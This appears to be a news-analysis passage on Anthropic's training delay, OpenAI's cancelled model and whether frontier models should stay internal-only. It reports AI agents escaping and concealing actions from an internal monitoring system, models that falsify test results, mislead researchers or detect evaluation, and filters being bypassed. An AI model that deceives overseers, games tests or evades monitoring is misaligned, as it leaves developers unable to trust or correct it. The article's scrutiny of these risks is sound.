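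Safety campaigners were less satisfied with Anthropic than investors were. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Anthropic therefore had a reputation to repair when it announced the delay. That gave it a motive to overstate the delay, but outside pressure is also meant to lead companies to make such decisions.

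### Checking the dates

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. The company says it is using the time to install new computing systems and reassign staff. Large training runs often need new systems, so even if the essay describes every step accurately, a reader cannot tell how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have needed anyway.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI, though less strongly. Its 11-day pause had a known trigger, a stated scope and a restart date, and outsiders could examine the flaw in Brotli. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is even easier to confirm, because the model did not appear in October. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI cancelled it mainly because of a failed alignment test or a disappointing product.

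Anthropic could settle much of this with little effort by letting METR's staff, who already work inside the company, check the original training schedule and publish what they find. It could also tell them now what standard the classifiers have to meet before the release pause ends. Otherwise the company can lower the standard, without anyone outside knowing, when a rival's launch makes waiting uncomfortable.

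### Keeping the strongest models in-house

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than the ones on sale, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

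No customer can misuse an internal-only model, and nobody can reach it by bypassing a filter. It also runs in fewer places than a model on general sale, so it is easier to monitor. If the main fear is that criminals will use a model to attack hospitals, keeping it inside the company protects against this much better than a classifier does.

Anthropic told Axios in reply that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the evidence supports this. OpenAI itself was running the agents in both the Hugging Face attack and the September escape. In its August statement, OpenAI accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. An internal model can still be stolen, and it works close to the company's code, credentials and unreleased research. METR and Redwood found that agents could have concealed hundreds of actions because of a weakness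 in OpenAI's internal system, which withholding a release would not have fixed.

The fault that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra could do more damage inside a company than outside it. A false report about a spreadsheet might inconvenience one customer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes how a model helping with AI research could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Such work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, but the company would rely on it when training and testing later models. A model too dishonest to sell should not be checking the safety of its successor, but canceling its launch does not by itself stop the company from using it that way.

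Private use may also speed up development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each make 12 months of progress in a year, and one of them builds a model that makes research 25 per cent faster. If it sells the model without restrictions, both companies make 15 months of progress and the distance between them stays the same. If it keeps the model to itself, it makes 15 months of progress while its rival makes 12. The frontier moves just as far in either case, but keeping the model private gives the company a three-month lead, about as large as the usual gap between the leading American companies.

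In that example, using the model only internally slows the rival but not the leader. The leader gives up revenue, which will eventually limit how many chips it can buy, but its lead grows. Withholding a model is therefore much less of a sacrifice than it appears, and other companies could reasonably see it as a threat. The leader could use its larger lead to pause, which would be the best outcome, but rivals would have to trust it to do so while knowing even less than usual about what it had.

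People outside the companies would also know less about the models. After a general release, outside researchers test the model, customers complain, and people find mistakes quickly. Readers found the hidden research limit in Fable 5's system card in a day, and Amazon's researchers soon found a way past its filters. A model that never leaves the company doesn't get this scrutiny unless evaluators are inside. Governments would take longer to learn what such models can do, and the public would debate AI based on products well behind the most capable models.

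A company that keeps its strongest model private for safety also has to restrict its own use of it. Anthropic did some of this when it delayed full internal deployment of one model and introduced the 14-day wait. Two weeks is a short time to find out whether a model is subtly dishonest, particularly if it can detect that it is being tested. Anthropic also told Axios that it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Slower releases would do little to reduce the danger the employees described unless OpenAI also slowed its own work with those models before release.
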